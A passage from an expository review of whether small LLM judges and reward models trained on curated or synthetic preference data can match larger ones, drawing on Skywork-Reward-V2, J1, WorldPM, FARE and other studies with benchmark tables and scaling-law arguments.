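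On JudgeBench, the Llama-3.1-8B judge scored 80.0, slightly above the 78.8 of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before giving a verdict. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 70.3 in the basic listing and 74.8, 81.9 and 86.2 at low, medium and high effort. The 1.7B judge scored 72.9, above o3-mini's score in the basic listing but below its score at every effort level.

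These scores make the reward models look closer to the reasoning models than they are. Random guessing would score 50% for a reward model but 25% for a generative judge, so the 8B judge is 30 points above chance and DeepSeek-R1 is 54 points above. The averages give JudgeBench's four subjects equal weight, which may be one reason DeepSeek-R1 scores higher here than the 68.9 Whitehouse and colleagues reported. The 8B judge's lead over DeepSeek-R1 comes from knowledge and maths, and it is behind on reasoning and coding.

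The new judges also supplied better rewards for training. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8B chat model with rewards from the Llama-3.1-8B judge, the chat model averaged 40.9 on four tests of its answers, compared with 34.4 when the rewards came from the team's older 27B reward model.

### More data with and without curation

The scores alone don't show whether selection or volume was responsible, since 26 million pairs is a lot of data. Liu and colleagues examined this with an early version of their data containing 16 million pairs. The table shows average scores at the start of the first stage and after some of its rounds, with more data in each round.

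| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

In the second stage, the researchers added another 12 million pairs. Without curation, these pairs did not raise the reward model's scores above the initial seed model's, but scores kept rising when the pairs were curated. The largest gains came in this stage, which added the most data.

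The last row of the table includes pairs that would otherwise have been discarded because people or models preferred the answer labelled as worse. The researchers kept these pairs and swapped their labels. This added four points by the eighth round, so many rejected pairs were useful examples with the wrong label. Without human guidance, swapping labels added only 0.3 points. In a later experiment, the researchers also swapped labels among the 14 million pairs missing from the final set. This raised the Llama-3.1-8B judge's average over seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6, although nobody checked these swapped pairs systematically.

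A smaller experiment, limited to the first round, measured the parts of the process separately. Filtering by language models alone improved the seed model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples added 0.9 points.

The people doing the "human curation" had a lot of machine help. In another experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the judge by 0.4 points. They improved it by 1.1 points when they also had the models' notes on each pair, and by 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and chatbots. The same annotators labelled a different subset of the data each time, and the subsets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain without help is not clearly an improvement.

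Errors that labellers share are one likely reason why 12 million extra pairs do so little. If most labellers favour long answers, for instance, each additional million pairs teaches the judge to favour them too. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this in early trials, where reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to rely on features such as text format. Random errors can't be the whole explanation, because they tend to cancel out. If a quarter of labels are wrong at random, the correct answer still wins three times as often as it loses, and more data makes that pattern clearer. Repetition is another likely cause, since public data sets often borrow from each other. Curation addresses both shared errors and repetition, by correcting labels and by looking for pairs that are difficult for the current judge.

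The clearest sign that a large volume isn't necessary comes from a single training run of an early 8B judge. After training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million curated pairs, its average score on six tests was already higher than the earlier 70B model's. That score was measured partway through the run, but there is little reason to think a separate model trained on only those pairs would do much worse. However, choosing those pairs depended on the whole selection process, including months of human work.

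Volume still helps once the pairs are good. Adding curated data kept raising scores well after the small judge had overtaken the 70B model. Simply pooling public data sets did not have this effect. A reward model trained on nearly all the popular ones together averaged 68.9, compared with 69.4 for the best single set.

Fully automatic filtering failed, but it may work with better labelling models, which might need less human guidance. On the gold set, language models without human examples agreed with the human-verified labels on 75% of objective questions and 63% of subjective ones. With human curation and similar gold examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. Liu and colleagues suspect that their labelling models were too weak, and they could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on millions of pairs.

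### How much of this data is synthetic

More than 99% of the 40 million samples contain prompts or answers written by language models. People originally labelled some of the pairs, but the team put all of those in the first stage. The tens of millions of pairs in the second stage therefore had labels from other sources, mostly models, and models also decided which of those pairs to keep.

By the definition used here, nearly all of the data is synthetic, but a small human-verified set influenced almost every decision about it. People's verdicts were used to guide the labelling models, test each new reward model and train one of the two final filters. Skywork-Reward-V2 is good evidence that synthetic data can produce a strong small judge if people supply some reliable labels to steer the selection. It is much weaker evidence about data generated and filtered entirely by machines, for which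 *Self-Taught Evaluators*, with a 70B model, remains the better example.

### The same data with different base models

Selection is not the only factor, because two base models of equal size gained unequally from the same pairs. The judge built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8 and the one built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3. This 6.5-point difference is larger than the 4.1 points between the Qwen3 judges with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The gap is especially wide on the hardest setting of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is the better presented one, with the Llama judge scoring 86.5 and the Qwen judge 70.1.

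Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) indicates that Llama is not simply a better starting point for judges. It compared 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters on RewardBench after training them on the same human-labelled data. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families consistently did better than Llama, and replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved scores by 3 to 14%.

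In the Skywork experiments the order was reversed, and Llama-3.1-8B beat both Gemma-2-9B (82.8) and Qwen2.5-7B (75.4). The best base model seems to depend on the data and the training recipe. The Skywork team may have developed its recipe around Llama, since its published learning curve comes from an early Llama judge, but that is a guess.

The base model's earlier training also matters. Ahrabian and colleagues trained two judges on the same preference data, one from the raw version of Llama-3.1-8B and the other from the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The first scored 72.9 and the second 83.2.

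Good data helps across model families. A judge built on Gemma-2-2B averaged 74.0 when trained on the Skywork data, while another team's judge built on the same model averaged about 66.

### Overlap with the tests

A judge can score well because it saw the test questions during training, and synthetic data makes this hard to rule out. About 5,000 prompts in the 2024 Skywork set appeared to overlap with RewardBench. The maintainers of RewardBench suspected that Llama-3.1-405B, which generated those prompts, had trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs and retrained their judges. Scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model, so the overlap had not inflated them.

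For the 2025 data, the team removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a test prompt. It later searched both prompts and answers for runs as short as five and had a large language model examine the matches. None was a real test item. This is a thorough check for copied text, but it would miss a test question that a model had reworded.

Results on RewardBench 2 are also somewhat reassuring. Malik and colleagues built it with new prompts written by people, whereas earlier tests mostly reused existing ones, and it appeared only shortly before the Skywork judges did. The Llama-3.1-8B judge still beat the earlier 70B model on it by 7.6 points. The 1.7B judge lost its lead there, mostly because it was weak on questions with several correct answers.

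### Judges trained on a few thousand examples

Skywork-Reward-V2 needed a huge pool to select from. Other teams have reached high scores with only thousands of examples by taking more care over what each example teaches.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits judging into two tasks. One model writes a rubric, a short list of criteria for the question, and a second model uses it to compare the answers. In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company. One answer is a complete paragraph, and the other is a long formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. An untrained 8B judge prefers the report because it looks thorough. With a rubric that rules out incomplete summaries, the judge chooses the paragraph.

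To create training examples, a teacher model with 235 billion parameters analysed each answer and quoted the passages that supported its analysis. It then wrote a rubric explaining why one answer was better. The researchers kept the rubric only if it led the teacher to the known label. They used 3,000 examples to train the rubric writer and another 3,000 to train the judge. Both models were built on Qwen3-8B.

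| Judge | Average on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without rubrics | 76.4 |
| With rubrics the teacher wrote in one step as training examples | 79.0 |
| With rubrics from the full method | 85.8 |
| The same, with a trained judge | 87.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 81.4 |

The second and third rows use the same source pairs and training set-up, so the 6.8-point difference comes from the quality of the rubrics. Increasing the rubric writer's training set from 1,000 to 12,000 examples raised the average only from 85.6 to 86.0. The judge improved between 1,000 and 3,000 examples and then stayed level up to 20,000.

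These averages are not comparable with the Skywork ones. On RM-Bench, for example, the same 70B model scores 70.9 in this study and 75.4 in the Skywork study.

In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) selected training data for their judge, RISE-Judge, by difficulty. They had GPT-4o judge existing preference pairs in both orders and compared its verdicts with the known labels. When GPT-4o was right both times, they used its written reasoning as an example for the new judge to imitate. They saved the pairs that GPT-4o got wrong, or judged differently when the order changed, for a second stage. The new judge wrote several verdicts on these pairs, and they used DPO to train it to prefer the correct ones.

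With 20,000 samples in each of two training stages, a 32B judge scored 92.7 on RewardBench. Wang, Xu and colleagues reached the same score with a 70B judge and 680,000 samples, 17 times the total. The difficult pairs contributed most. A judge trained only by imitation scored 87.7, hardly more than the 87.0 of the standard Qwen2.5-32B chat model. DPO on the difficult pairs, without the imitation stage, raised that chat model's score to 91.8. Doubling the second stage to 40,000 samples brought no obvious improvement.

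Yu and colleagues' smaller 7B judge needed more data, 73,000 samples in all, and reached only 88.2, so careful selection did not bring it level with the 32B judge. Its training was still data-efficient, since the 8B judge from Wang, Xu and colleagues scored 88.7 with 680,000 samples.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8B judge whose developers curated their training data but still used 577,000 data points from 16 public datasets. They used a reward model to remove low-scoring examples from four of the largest datasets, discarded written critiques that did not match their verdicts, and tested each dataset separately before including it. Across 11 tests in three kinds of task, the judge averaged 0.756, compared with 0.660 for the Llama model it started from and 0.779 for GPT-4o. Training therefore closed 81% of the gap between the Llama model and GPT-4o. The 8B judge trained on 680,000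 samples did almost as well, averaging 0.749.

The developers also ran one of the few direct tests of selection with the amount of data held constant. They compared examples chosen by the reward model with random samples from the same set. Selection clearly helped with some data sets and made much less difference with others. This fits the Skywork finding that an automatic filter is not reliably useful, and suggests that the benefit depends on how many bad examples a set contains.

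*Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) reports a test that the vendor Together AI ran itself. Training on 5,407 preference pairs from RewardBench 2 raised a 120B model's accuracy from 57.9% to 62.6% on 297 held-out examples from the same benchmark. The trained model got three more examples right than GPT-5.2, but similar training made a 235B model slightly worse.

### Why the gains might level off

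Supporters of larger data sets can reply that these plateaus reflect particular training setups. The judge in *CDRRM* receives a rubric that already names the decisive criteria, and Liu and colleagues think this is why it needs so few examples. A judge that has to work out the criteria itself might keep improving with more examples. All the examples also came from one collection of 35,600 samples and one teacher, so the later ones may have added little variety. Banerjee and colleagues suspected the same of their synthetic data, where gains also levelled off early.

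The choice of test could also hide gains from more data. Yu and colleagues varied the amount of data only on RewardBench, where their judge already scored 92.7 and had little room to improve. Gains at that level are weak evidence of how a judge would do on harder tests. With Skywork's curated data, the average score across a set of tests that included several harder ones was still rising after millions of pairs.

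The type of judge may account for part of the difference. A reward model has to learn from labels how to turn an answer into a score, while a generative judge can already compare two answers in writing before any judge training. A few thousand good examples may be enough to teach it to use that ability well, for instance by checking each answer against explicit criteria. More examples of the same kind would then help only if they taught the model to recognise errors it could not recognise before.

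## The view that the small model's ability sets the limit

Supporters of this view think a judge can only catch mistakes that it has the knowledge and reasoning to recognise, and that preference pairs teach it little of either. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that fooled Anthropic's early reward models. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply honestly says "I don't know" and suggests searching online. The other fluently explains that the country has 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent reply, although there are actually 538 electors and a candidate needs 270 votes to win. A judge that has never learned these facts can't detect the mistake, and a label marking the honest reply as better would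 not identify the wrong numbers.

Labels also carry very little information, at most one bit each, because each one only picks between two answers. The 22,000 labels that Whitehouse and colleagues used for *J1* therefore hold less than three kilobytes, about as much as a page of plain text. That is too little to teach a model chemistry, but it may be enough to teach a model that already knows chemistry to check the chemistry before giving a verdict. If judge training works like this, scores should rise until the judge makes full use of what it knows, then plateau at a level that depends on the base model. The argument is weaker for training data that includes a teacher's written reasoning, which can contain facts the small model lacks.

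The alternative view is that a small model trained on enough pairs can match a large one trained on fewer. Estimates of how many extra pairs this takes differ widely across experiments that varied both data and model size.

### An early exchange rate between data and size

Bai and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The data came from crowdworkers who chatted with language models and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. On this helpfulness data, accuracy roughly followed a formula:

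accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons in the training data. Both logarithms are zero for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons, so the formula gives that model an accuracy of 72%. The other two numbers determine how much accuracy changes with size and with data.

Making a model ten times smaller lowers its accuracy by 0.007 · log 10. To make up the loss, its developers must multiply the data by k, where 0.015 · log k = 0.007 · log 10, so k = 10^(0.007/0.015), or about 2.9. By the same calculation, an 8B judge needs about 2.8 times as much data as a 70B judge. If the 70B judge learned from 100,000 pairs, the 8B judge would need about 275,000. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a synthetic pair costs one to two cents, so the extra 175,000 or so pairs would cost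 between $1,750 and $3,500.

Bai and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. The base changes the size of the effects but not the exchange rate. Ten times as much data adds 3.5 points of accuracy if the logarithm is natural and 1.5 points if it is base 10.

If this exchange rate held for synthetic data and harder tests, the third view would be wrong in practice, because generating nearly three times as much data is easy. There are several reasons to doubt that it holds. People supplied all the labels. The models had also already trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which D leaves out. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same crowdworkers, so a small model could do well by learning what those people tended to like. The election question came from a separate test that Anthropic researchers had written by hand, and the same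 kind of training was not enough on that test.

The formula also failed on a second dataset, in which people had compared summaries. There, accuracy's behaviour shifted sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, rather than changing smoothly with size. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. If so, a judge may need to be roughly as capable as the model it judges before more data helps much, but they did not test this.

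The *JudgeLM* results, where GPT-4 wrote the labels, imply that extra data makes up for a smaller model much less than the formula predicts. According to the formula, a 7B judge should need about twice as much data as a 33B judge to match it. Zhu and colleagues trained the 7B judge on 29 times as much data, and it still scored lower.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used far more data and a wider range of tests. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and labelled the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs. The labels are human votes, so the results concern preference data in general, not synthetic data.

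The researchers tracked the models' loss (the Bradley-Terry penalty for ranking a pair wrongly) on 12 tests from outside the forum. The effect of more data depended on the kind of test.

| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (3 tests) | Steady improvement | Steady improvement | Steady improvement |
| Objective knowledge and skills (6 tests) | No improvement on any | Slight improvement on two, worse on some harder ones | Improvement throughout |
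| Subjective preference (3 tests) | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The planted flaws included factual errors inserted into good answers, as well as polished answers that missed the point of the question. Even the smallest model got better at spotting these flaws as its training data grew, which supports the view that small judges lack examples.

The results on objective tests, which cover maths, coding, knowledge and precise instructions, fit the third view much better. The 7B model improved slightly on simple programming tasks and on instruction following, but its loss rose on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and on a harder coding test. The same 15 million pairs improved the 72B model in every area.

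Loss can rise without accuracy falling, because the penalty also grows when a model becomes more confident in verdicts that were already wrong. Forum votes are also an indirect way to teach correctness, and pairs labeled from known solutions might have helped the small models more.

On subjective preference, the 1.5B model was clearly worse than the 7B and 72B models, which were about equal. Wang, Lin and colleagues think differences in taste are part of the reason. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. They were right on 82% of forum pairs in which the better answer was longer, but on only 57% of pairs in which it was shorter. With more training, accuracy on the second group slowly rose and the preference for length weakened. GPT-4 and visitors to Chatbot Arena often prefer longer answers, so a judge that stops favouring length can score lower when tested against their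 preferences. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model with both groups of human raters, but more data still brought no improvement.

### The same extra data at two sizes

A second experiment in *WorldPM* shows more directly how data and size interact. The researchers started with 7B and 72B models, with and without the forum training, and trained each further on public preference datasets. The table shows accuracy on the half of PPE with checkable answers, averaged over its five subjects and adjusted for length and formatting.

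| Training data | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs (HelpSteer2) | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| 15 million forum pairs, then the same 7,000 | 65.2 | 70.8 |
| 800,000 pairs (RLHFlow) | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| 15 million forum pairs, then the same 800,000 | 69.4 | 74.8 |

When trained on only 7,000 pairs, the 72B judge was barely ahead of the 7B judge. Training first on the forum pairs added 5.3 points to the 72B judge's score but only 0.8 to the 7B judge's. In *JudgeLM*, by contrast, the smallest judge gained the most. The results probably differ because *JudgeLM* measured agreement with the labeller on similar questions, while PPE measures whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

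The table also shows that more data can make up for a smaller model. A 7B judge with 800,000 pairs beat a 72B judge with 7,000, by 68.3 to 65.5. But it took much more data on the two subjects that depend most on knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many fields, the 7B judge needed the forum pairs as well as the 800,000 to reach 70.3, about the same as the 72B judge's 70.2 with 7,000. On GPQA, the same two judges scored 57.6 and 57.7. The small judge was trained on more than 2,000 times as many pairs, while by the formula from Bai and colleagues about three times as many should be enough. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the datasets differ in kind as well as in size, and 7,000 well-chosen pairs may be as useful as a much larger number of forum votes. Still, the gap suggests that the formula is far too optimistic for judging that depends on knowledge.

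### Small judges with labels from a 70B model

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, came close to testing the strategy directly. A large judge supplied every label, and only small models learned from them. The experiment, from September 2026, had four steps:

1. A 4B chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena.
2. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored the answers. The researchers paired them up, 300 pairs per prompt, and labelled the answer with the higher score as better.
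3. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.
4. Each small judge picked its favourite from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the 70B model scored its choices.

The outcome is the gain, meaning how much better the chosen answer is than an average one according to the 70B model. Choosing from more answers helps at first. It can eventually hurt, because a larger pool contains more answers that score well only through the small judge's mistakes. The researchers therefore tried many pool sizes for each judge and recorded the highest gain. As the number of comparisons grew, this peak closely followed a simple law:

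peak gain ≈ a + b · √(log M)

M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from. The number b sets how steeply the gain rises with more data, and a shifts the whole curve up or down. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each model size, so the law has no term for size.

The square root of a logarithm comes from a simple fact about picking the best of many things. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. A hundred times as many answers therefore adds only 1.4. In general, the best of n answers is at most σ · √(2 log n) above the mean on average, where σ is the standard deviation. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers. A judge that knew nothing except those comparisons could do no better than find the best answer among them. Aouad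 and colleagues turned this into a proof that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K measures how far the selection moves from the answers the chat model would normally give. When a judge picks the best of N answers, K is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8 for a pool of 8,192. The smaller of the two terms sets the bound, so a larger pool doesn't help if the judge has little data, and more data doesn't help if the pool is small.

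The law explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the gain at all three sizes, while a straight line in M explained only about half. The gain still rose in the same way when the researchers made the labels so noisy that about a third of the 300,000 differed from the 70B model's ranking. This is what one would expect if random errors cancel out.

The law predicts very slow progress for a judge of fixed size. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Ten times more data, or three million comparisons, would raise it to 3.86, a gain 30% as large as the first. A second gain as large as the first would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, which would cost $12 million at one cent each.

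Predictions this far outside the data are uncertain. For the 0.6B model, a law based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and under that law 150 million comparisons would be enough to repeat the improvement. Under both laws, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data.

Neither law has a ceiling, so the experiment does not show that a small judge stops improving. It also does not show how much data a 0.6B judge would need to match a 4B one, because that depends on the fitted values of a and b, and the researchers plotted the curves but did not print those values. The proof explains why extra comparisons bring diminishing gains, but it assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about quality. A real judge starts with everything its base model learned from ordinary text. Supporters of the third view consider this prior knowledge decisive, and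 the proof does not show how much of it a larger model has.

The way the training sets grew may also have made data look less useful than it is. Every set had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest only 1,000. The largest set would have been far more varied if each of its 300,000 comparisons had used a different prompt. And the measure of success was the 70B model's own score, not accuracy on questions with known answers.

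### One recipe, two sizes

Other evidence comes from teams that trained a small and a large judge the same way on the same synthetic data. Whitehouse and colleagues did this for *J1*, with base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also published scores for both sizes of EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*.

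EvalPlanner writes a plan for judging the answers from the question alone. For a request to extract two details about a restaurant, the plan might be to check that the answer includes both details, states them accurately, and adds nothing else. The judge then carries out the plan and gives a verdict. For each training pair, the model writes five plans and carries out each one eight times, four times with the answers in each order. DPO then trains it to prefer the attempts that reached the right verdict. *J1* used reinforcement learning on the same synthetic pairs.

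| Judge | JudgeBench, 8B | JudgeBench, 70B | PPE checkable, 8B | PPE checkable, 70B | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.3 | 48.6 | 54.7 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 85.4 |
| EvalPlanner | 30.2 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 70.2 | 83.0 | 93.8 |
| J1 | 42.0 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 93.3 |

On JudgeBench and the part of PPE with checkable answers, neither trained 8B judge matched the 70B model without judge training. Training with *J1* widened the gap between the two sizes from 16.3 to 18.0 points on JudgeBench and from 11.0 to 13.7 on PPE. EvalPlanner also widened it, making the 8B model slightly worse on both tests while improving the 70B model by 8.0 and 4.5 points. The 8B judges narrowed the gap only on RewardBench, where the 70B judges had little room left to improve.

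EvalPlanner's method may suit strong models better because, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, a judge can't learn from pairs it never gets right. A weak model therefore loses more of the hard pairs it most needs to learn from.

More data of the same kind barely improved even the large judge. When Saha and colleagues increased EvalPlanner's training set from 5,000 to 22,000 pairs in a single round of DPO, the 70B judge's RewardBench score rose from 92.3 to 92.5. When they instead used the extra 17,000 pairs in a second round, with new plans and reasoning from the improved judge, the score reached 93.9. The quality of the reasoning in the training data mattered more than the number of pairs, and that quality depends on the model that writes the reasoning.

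Parameter count is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Saha and colleagues trained EvalPlanner from two versions of the 70B Llama model that began with similar JudgeBench scores. Training raised the score of the older version, Llama-3.1, by 0.6 points, from 50.3 to 50.9, and the score of Llama-3.3 by 8.0 points. The 8B judges started from Llama-3.1 and the 70B judges in the table from Llama-3.3, so some of the difference between them may come from the version rather than the size.

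Inconsistency accounts for part of the gap on JudgeBench. The 8B *J1* judge changed its verdict on 28% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, compared with 21% for the 70B judge. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained versions that score one answer at a time, so that order can't matter. These scored 57.7 at 8B and 60.0 at 70B. However, the 70B version gave equal scores to twice as many pairs as the 8B version, and a tie counts as a failure. If a tie counted as half right, the scores would be 61.7 and 68.3, a gap of 6.6 points, compared with 18 for the judges that see both answers together. These differences are imprecise because JudgeBench has only 350 pairs. On PPE's checkable answers, with about 12,700 pairs, the versions that score one answer at a time were still 11 points apart (53.8 and 65.0), so order doesn't explain most of the small judge's weakness there.

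Majority voting didn't close the gap either. Taking the small judge's majority verdict over 32 judgments of each PPE pair raised its score on the checkable answers from 59.2 to 61.9, still below the untrained 70B model's 65.7.

These results show what one recipe can do with about 22,000 synthetic pairs, not the most that an 8B model can do. The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 judge, which also started from Llama-3.1, scored 83.4 on PPE's checkable answers after training on 26 million curated pairs, about ten points more than the 70B *J1* judge. If an 8B model has a limit on this test, it is well above 59.2. The size comparison does show that a stronger model often gains more from a fixed set of pairs, which makes it hard for a small judge to catch up if both learn from the same data.

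### Do small judges learn to judge at all?

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that training turns a small model into a task-specific classifier, which recognises patterns in one kind of data and loses the general ability to follow instructions. They tested four open judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters, including the 7B JudgeLM judge. All four came close to GPT-4 or beat it on tests built the same way as their training data, but did much worse on other tests.

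JudgeLM, for example, scored 82.4% on its own test, where GPT-4 scored 84.2%. On comparisons involving multi-turn conversations, it scored 48.7% and GPT-4 scored 66.9%. Its worst results came on LLMBar, which includes pairs where the wrong answer is better written. On the four sets of such pairs, JudgeLM was right 23% to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time.

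Changing the trained judges' instructions also had little effect on their responses. When the researchers prompted JudgeLM and another judge, PandaLM, to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both kept to their trained format and gave no reasoning first. Auto-J, a 13B judge, scored 58.3% on a test of factual accuracy with instructions specific to factual accuracy, and 59.6% with its usual general instructions.

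To test the classifier explanation, Huang and colleagues trained three models on the same data. One was a 7B chatbot that wrote its verdicts. Another was the same chatbot with its text output replaced by a simple classification layer. The third was DeBERTa, an older model about 20 times smaller that classifies text rather than writing it. They scored 82.4, 82.2 and 81.3, respectively, on JudgeLM's test. The results were similarly close on two of the other three datasets. On the third, DeBERTa did much worse, possibly because many of the texts were too long for it. The three models also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4.

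If a model 20 times smaller does equally well, the test doesn't require much knowledge or reasoning. This could explain why so little extra data seemed to make up for a smaller model in the formula from Bai and colleagues. They also tested their models on the kind of data they had used for training. A small judge can match a large one on familiar material by learning its patterns, then fall behind when the material changes.

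However, this argument is as much about narrow training data as about small models. The four judges were trained on one or two fixed formats, and most started from older base models. The 8B judge from Wang, Xu and colleagues, trained on a much broader mixture, kept a small lead over GPT-4o on comparisons even when its most familiar test was left out. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* covers a still wider range of tasks. The bias towards well-written wrong answers is also not fixed in small models. In *WorldPM*, more data helped even the 1.5B model on the three tests with planted flaws, one of which was LLMBar.

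Broader training seems to solve the problem of format and much of the problem of style, but it is less clear that it makes up for missing knowledge. A judge can learn from varied examples to ignore polish and follow unfamiliar instructions, but rejecting the answer with 270 electors still requires knowing that there are 538. Huang and colleagues accept that small judges work well on familiar material, and suggest passing the judges' low-confidence cases to GPT-4.

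## How much of the gap closes on each kind of task

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu and colleagues trained two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, on one large mixture of data and tested them on several kinds of judging. FARE-20B closed about a fifth of its gap to OpenAI's GPT-5 at telling right answers from wrong ones on hard questions, but nearly all of it at finding the faulty step in a mathematical solution.

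### FARE's data and training

FARE's training set has 2.5 million samples. About 1.4 million come from existing datasets, with labels from people and strong models. Those datasets leaned towards chat and contained few of the hard questions that developers now use to train reasoning models. Xu and colleagues generated the other 1.1 million samples by inserting errors into tool calls and grading sampled answers against known solutions. FARE's results are therefore evidence about a mixture of human and synthetic labels, as are those of the judges trained on 680,000 samples.

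A third of the samples ask the judge to compare two answers. The rest ask it to find a faulty step, decide whether a single answer is correct (with or without a reference answer), or rate an answer from 1 to 5. Training repeats this loop:

1. Take a batch of samples the judge has not seen, 50,000 for FARE-8B or 250,000 for FARE-20B.
2. Have the current judge write four verdicts with reasoning on each sample.
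3. Keep one correct verdict, chosen at random, and drop the sample if all four are wrong.
4. Delete the reasoning from a fixed share of these verdicts (40% for the 8B judge, 60% for the 20B), so that the judge also learns to give a bare verdict.
5. Train on the results, starting with samples the judge got right every time and ending with those it got right once.

At these batch sizes, one pass through the data takes about 50 rounds for FARE-8B and 10 for FARE-20B. Each round uses new samples, whereas *Self-Taught Evaluators* reused the same instructions.

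### FARE-20B against GPT-5

FARE-20B was trained from gpt-oss-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, gpt-oss-20B judged 208 correctly in both response orders, FARE-20B 225 and GPT-5 297. Training closed 17 pairs of the 89-pair gap between the base model and GPT-5, or 19%. The table applies the same calculation to the other tests.

| What the judge does | Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 | Gap closed |
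|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the correct answer | JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 | 19% |
| Picks the correct answer | ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 | 23% |
| Picks the correct answer | PPE, checkable answers | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 | 18% |
| Sees past style to subtle errors | RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 | 15% |
| Checks an answer against a reference | VerifyBench | 92.0 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 72% |
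| Does the same on harder cases | VerifyBench-Hard | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 22% |
| Finds the faulty step in a maths solution | ProcessBench | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 98% |
| Chooses the right use of a tool | When2Call | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 | 106% |

ReasoningJudgeBench covers more kinds of reasoning than JudgeBench, including reasoning about cause and effect. In When2Call, a chatbot must either call a tool, ask a follow-up question, answer directly or decline, and the judge picks the better of two responses. The ProcessBench figures are F1 scores, which combine performance on solutions with and without errors.

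On the two ProcessBench sources with the hardest problems, FARE-20B scored 80.0 to GPT-5's 80.6 on one and 79.9 to GPT-5's 76.9 on the other, so its overall score does not come only from easy problems.

Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks when they had the judges choose the best of ten answers written by Llama-3.1-8B. On competition maths, Llama's ordinary answers were right 24.7% of the time, and a perfect judge would have raised that to 53.5%. FARE-20B reached 50.8%, or 91% of the possible improvement. On a hard coding test, it achieved only 40% of the possible improvement. FARE-8B achieved 38% of the possible improvement in maths and 13% in coding.

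### When the share misleads

The share of the gap closed is not very informative when the gap is small. On VerifyBench, the standard Qwen3-8B chat model scores 94.0 and GPT-5 scores 96.1. FARE-8B scores 93.2, and that 0.8-point loss counts as closing −38% of the gap. The share is also noisy when the test is small. Getting ten more JudgeBench pairs right would have raised FARE-20B's share to 30%, and getting ten fewer right would have lowered it to 8%.

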